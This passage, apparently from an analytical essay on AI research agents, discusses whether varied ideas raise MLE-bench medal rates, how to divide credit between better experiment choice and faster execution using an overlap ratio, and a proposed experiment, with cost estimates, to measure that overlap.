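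Nobody ran the same check on the human experts. Being unable to work with the code may hurt them more than it hurts an AI model, especially if they are used to noticing problems while programming. In that case, the expert baseline is too low, and the models' lead over people is smaller than it looks.

### Do varied ideas help because they are better?

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI agents do better when they consider a wider range of ideas. The study used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent can earn a medal by scoring as well as the top human entrants. Across about 11,000 attempts, agents that planned to use more kinds of model won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. Agents built on stronger language models also produced more varied ideas, so the correlation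 alone doesn't show that variety helps.

The team therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with one language model, DeepSeek R1, and two programs for organising its search. They compared the agent's usual instructions, which encouraged variety, with a version in which they asked for similar ideas. With the 
second version, the share of competitions in which the agent's first five drafts used at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%.

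| Search program | Medal rate, varied ideas | Medal rate, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Always builds on the best solution so far | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Also explores weaker branches | 47.0% | 38.6% |

The failures suggest that this is not a clear gain from choosing better. About half of the drop came from two competitions, both about rewriting text as it would be spoken. Agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to get it working and ran out of time. Agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but had other ideas to try.

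Variety can help even if every idea is equally good. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being able to implement any given kind of idea. If it tries five versions of one kind, and they either all work or all fail, it has a 60% chance of getting something to work. If it tries five unrelated kinds, the chance is 99%. An agent that could implement everything would gain nothing from variety in this example.

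So at least half of the effect seems to come from avoiding ideas the agent couldn't carry out. The rest could reflect better ideas, or further, less obvious implementation failures. Changing the instructions may also have affected more than variety. When Audran-Reiss and colleagues instead varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random, the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%. They suspect that temperature affects implementation as well as variety, and suggest using separate models for ideas and code in future work.

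Other tests point to a similar mixture. In *FML-bench* (2025), among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely did better. When the agent stayed the same and the language model changed, breadth of exploration was not decisive, and differences in the models' reasoning and coding also mattered. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared ideas from several AI systems before anyone implemented them. Systems built to carry out whole projects had the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also had the least original ones.

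Part of choosing experiments well is knowing which ones one can carry out. An ambitious experiment can be the right choice for a strong programmer but a waste of time for a weak one. A score for choosing therefore always depends on who or what carries out the experiments, which in TasteVal is the fixed coding agent.

### Dividing the credit when the gains overlap

Earlier, logarithms split the speedup cleanly because the gains from better choice and faster execution multiplied exactly. Suppose now that a project needs 60 one-day experiments, run one after another. Better choice alone would cut this to ten experiments, which would take ten days. A machine that runs ten experiments at once would finish all 60 in six days without any better choice.

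Both changes together cut the project to two days, not the one day it would take if the gains multiplied. The planner needed only ten experiments because it saw each result before choosing the next. When it has to pick ten at a time, it makes some poor choices and needs 20 experiments.

| | One experiment at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Old choices | 60 days | 6 days |
| Better choices | 10 days | 2 days |

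The total speed-up is 30-fold. If better choice is added first, it cuts 60 days to ten and accounts for ln 6 / ln 30, or 53%, of the logarithmic speed-up. If the machine is added first, better choice cuts six days to two and accounts for ln 3 / ln 30, or 32%. The share depends on the order even with logarithms, because better choice speeds up the work 6-fold without the machine and 3-fold with it.

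Averaging the two orders gives 42%, which divides the credit fairly but doesn't help with any decision. A laboratory that already owns the machine should expect a threefold speedup from adding a planner, while one that already has the planner should expect a fivefold speedup from adding the machine, from ten days to two.

It is more informative to report the overlap separately:

overlap = (time with both × time with neither) / (time with better choice only × time with faster execution only)

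Here the ratio is (2 × 60) / (10 × 6), or 2, so the project takes twice as long as it would if the gains multiplied. A ratio of 1 means there is no overlap, and a ratio below 1 means each improvement makes the other more valuable.

Values below 1 are also possible, since good ideas help little to someone who can't implement them. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from leading papers and top competition entries, but the agent's results did not consistently improve. A more skilled programmer might have gotten better results from the same ideas.

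### An experiment that would measure the overlap

Measuring the overlap requires results for all four cells of the table. TasteVal already separates the two jobs, so a team could test a weaker and a stronger Researcher on the same problems, each with both a slower and a faster way of carrying out experiments. The faster way could use a quicker coding agent, several processors instead of one, or both. The team should ideally test these two changes separately, because only running experiments in parallel reduces the feedback the Researcher gets.

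The team would set a target score in advance and record how long each attempt took to reach it. They would measure elapsed time because processor time would miss most of the benefit of faster coding. They would have to count attempts that never reached the target as taking longer than the time limit, because dropping them would make the weakest combination look too good.

It also matters whether the Researchers know how fast their experiments will run. A Researcher that knows may switch to many quick tests, as people do when experiments take little time. Running the study with and without this information would show how much of the overlap comes from changed choices.

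The existing results give a rough idea of how large the study would need to be. The interval of 0.69 to 1.67 implies a standard error of about 0.23 on the logarithm of one ratio between two versions. The overlap compares two such ratios, so with eight problems its standard error would be about 0.32 if the errors are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting an overlap of 2, the study would need about 14 problems. With six attempts in each cell, that makes 336 attempts, or about $95,000 if each costs as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5.

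Detecting an overlap of 1.2 would be much harder and would take about 190 problems. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each of theirs, so the extra problems alone would take about 5,500 hours of work.

A longer version could also test whether people or AI systems learn to choose better by running more experiments. Each Researcher would keep its notes and work through a series of new problems in the same field. If Researchers with fast execution need progressively fewer experiments than slower ones who started out equally good at choosing, then part of their apparent advantage in choosing on later problems is a delayed benefit of throughput.
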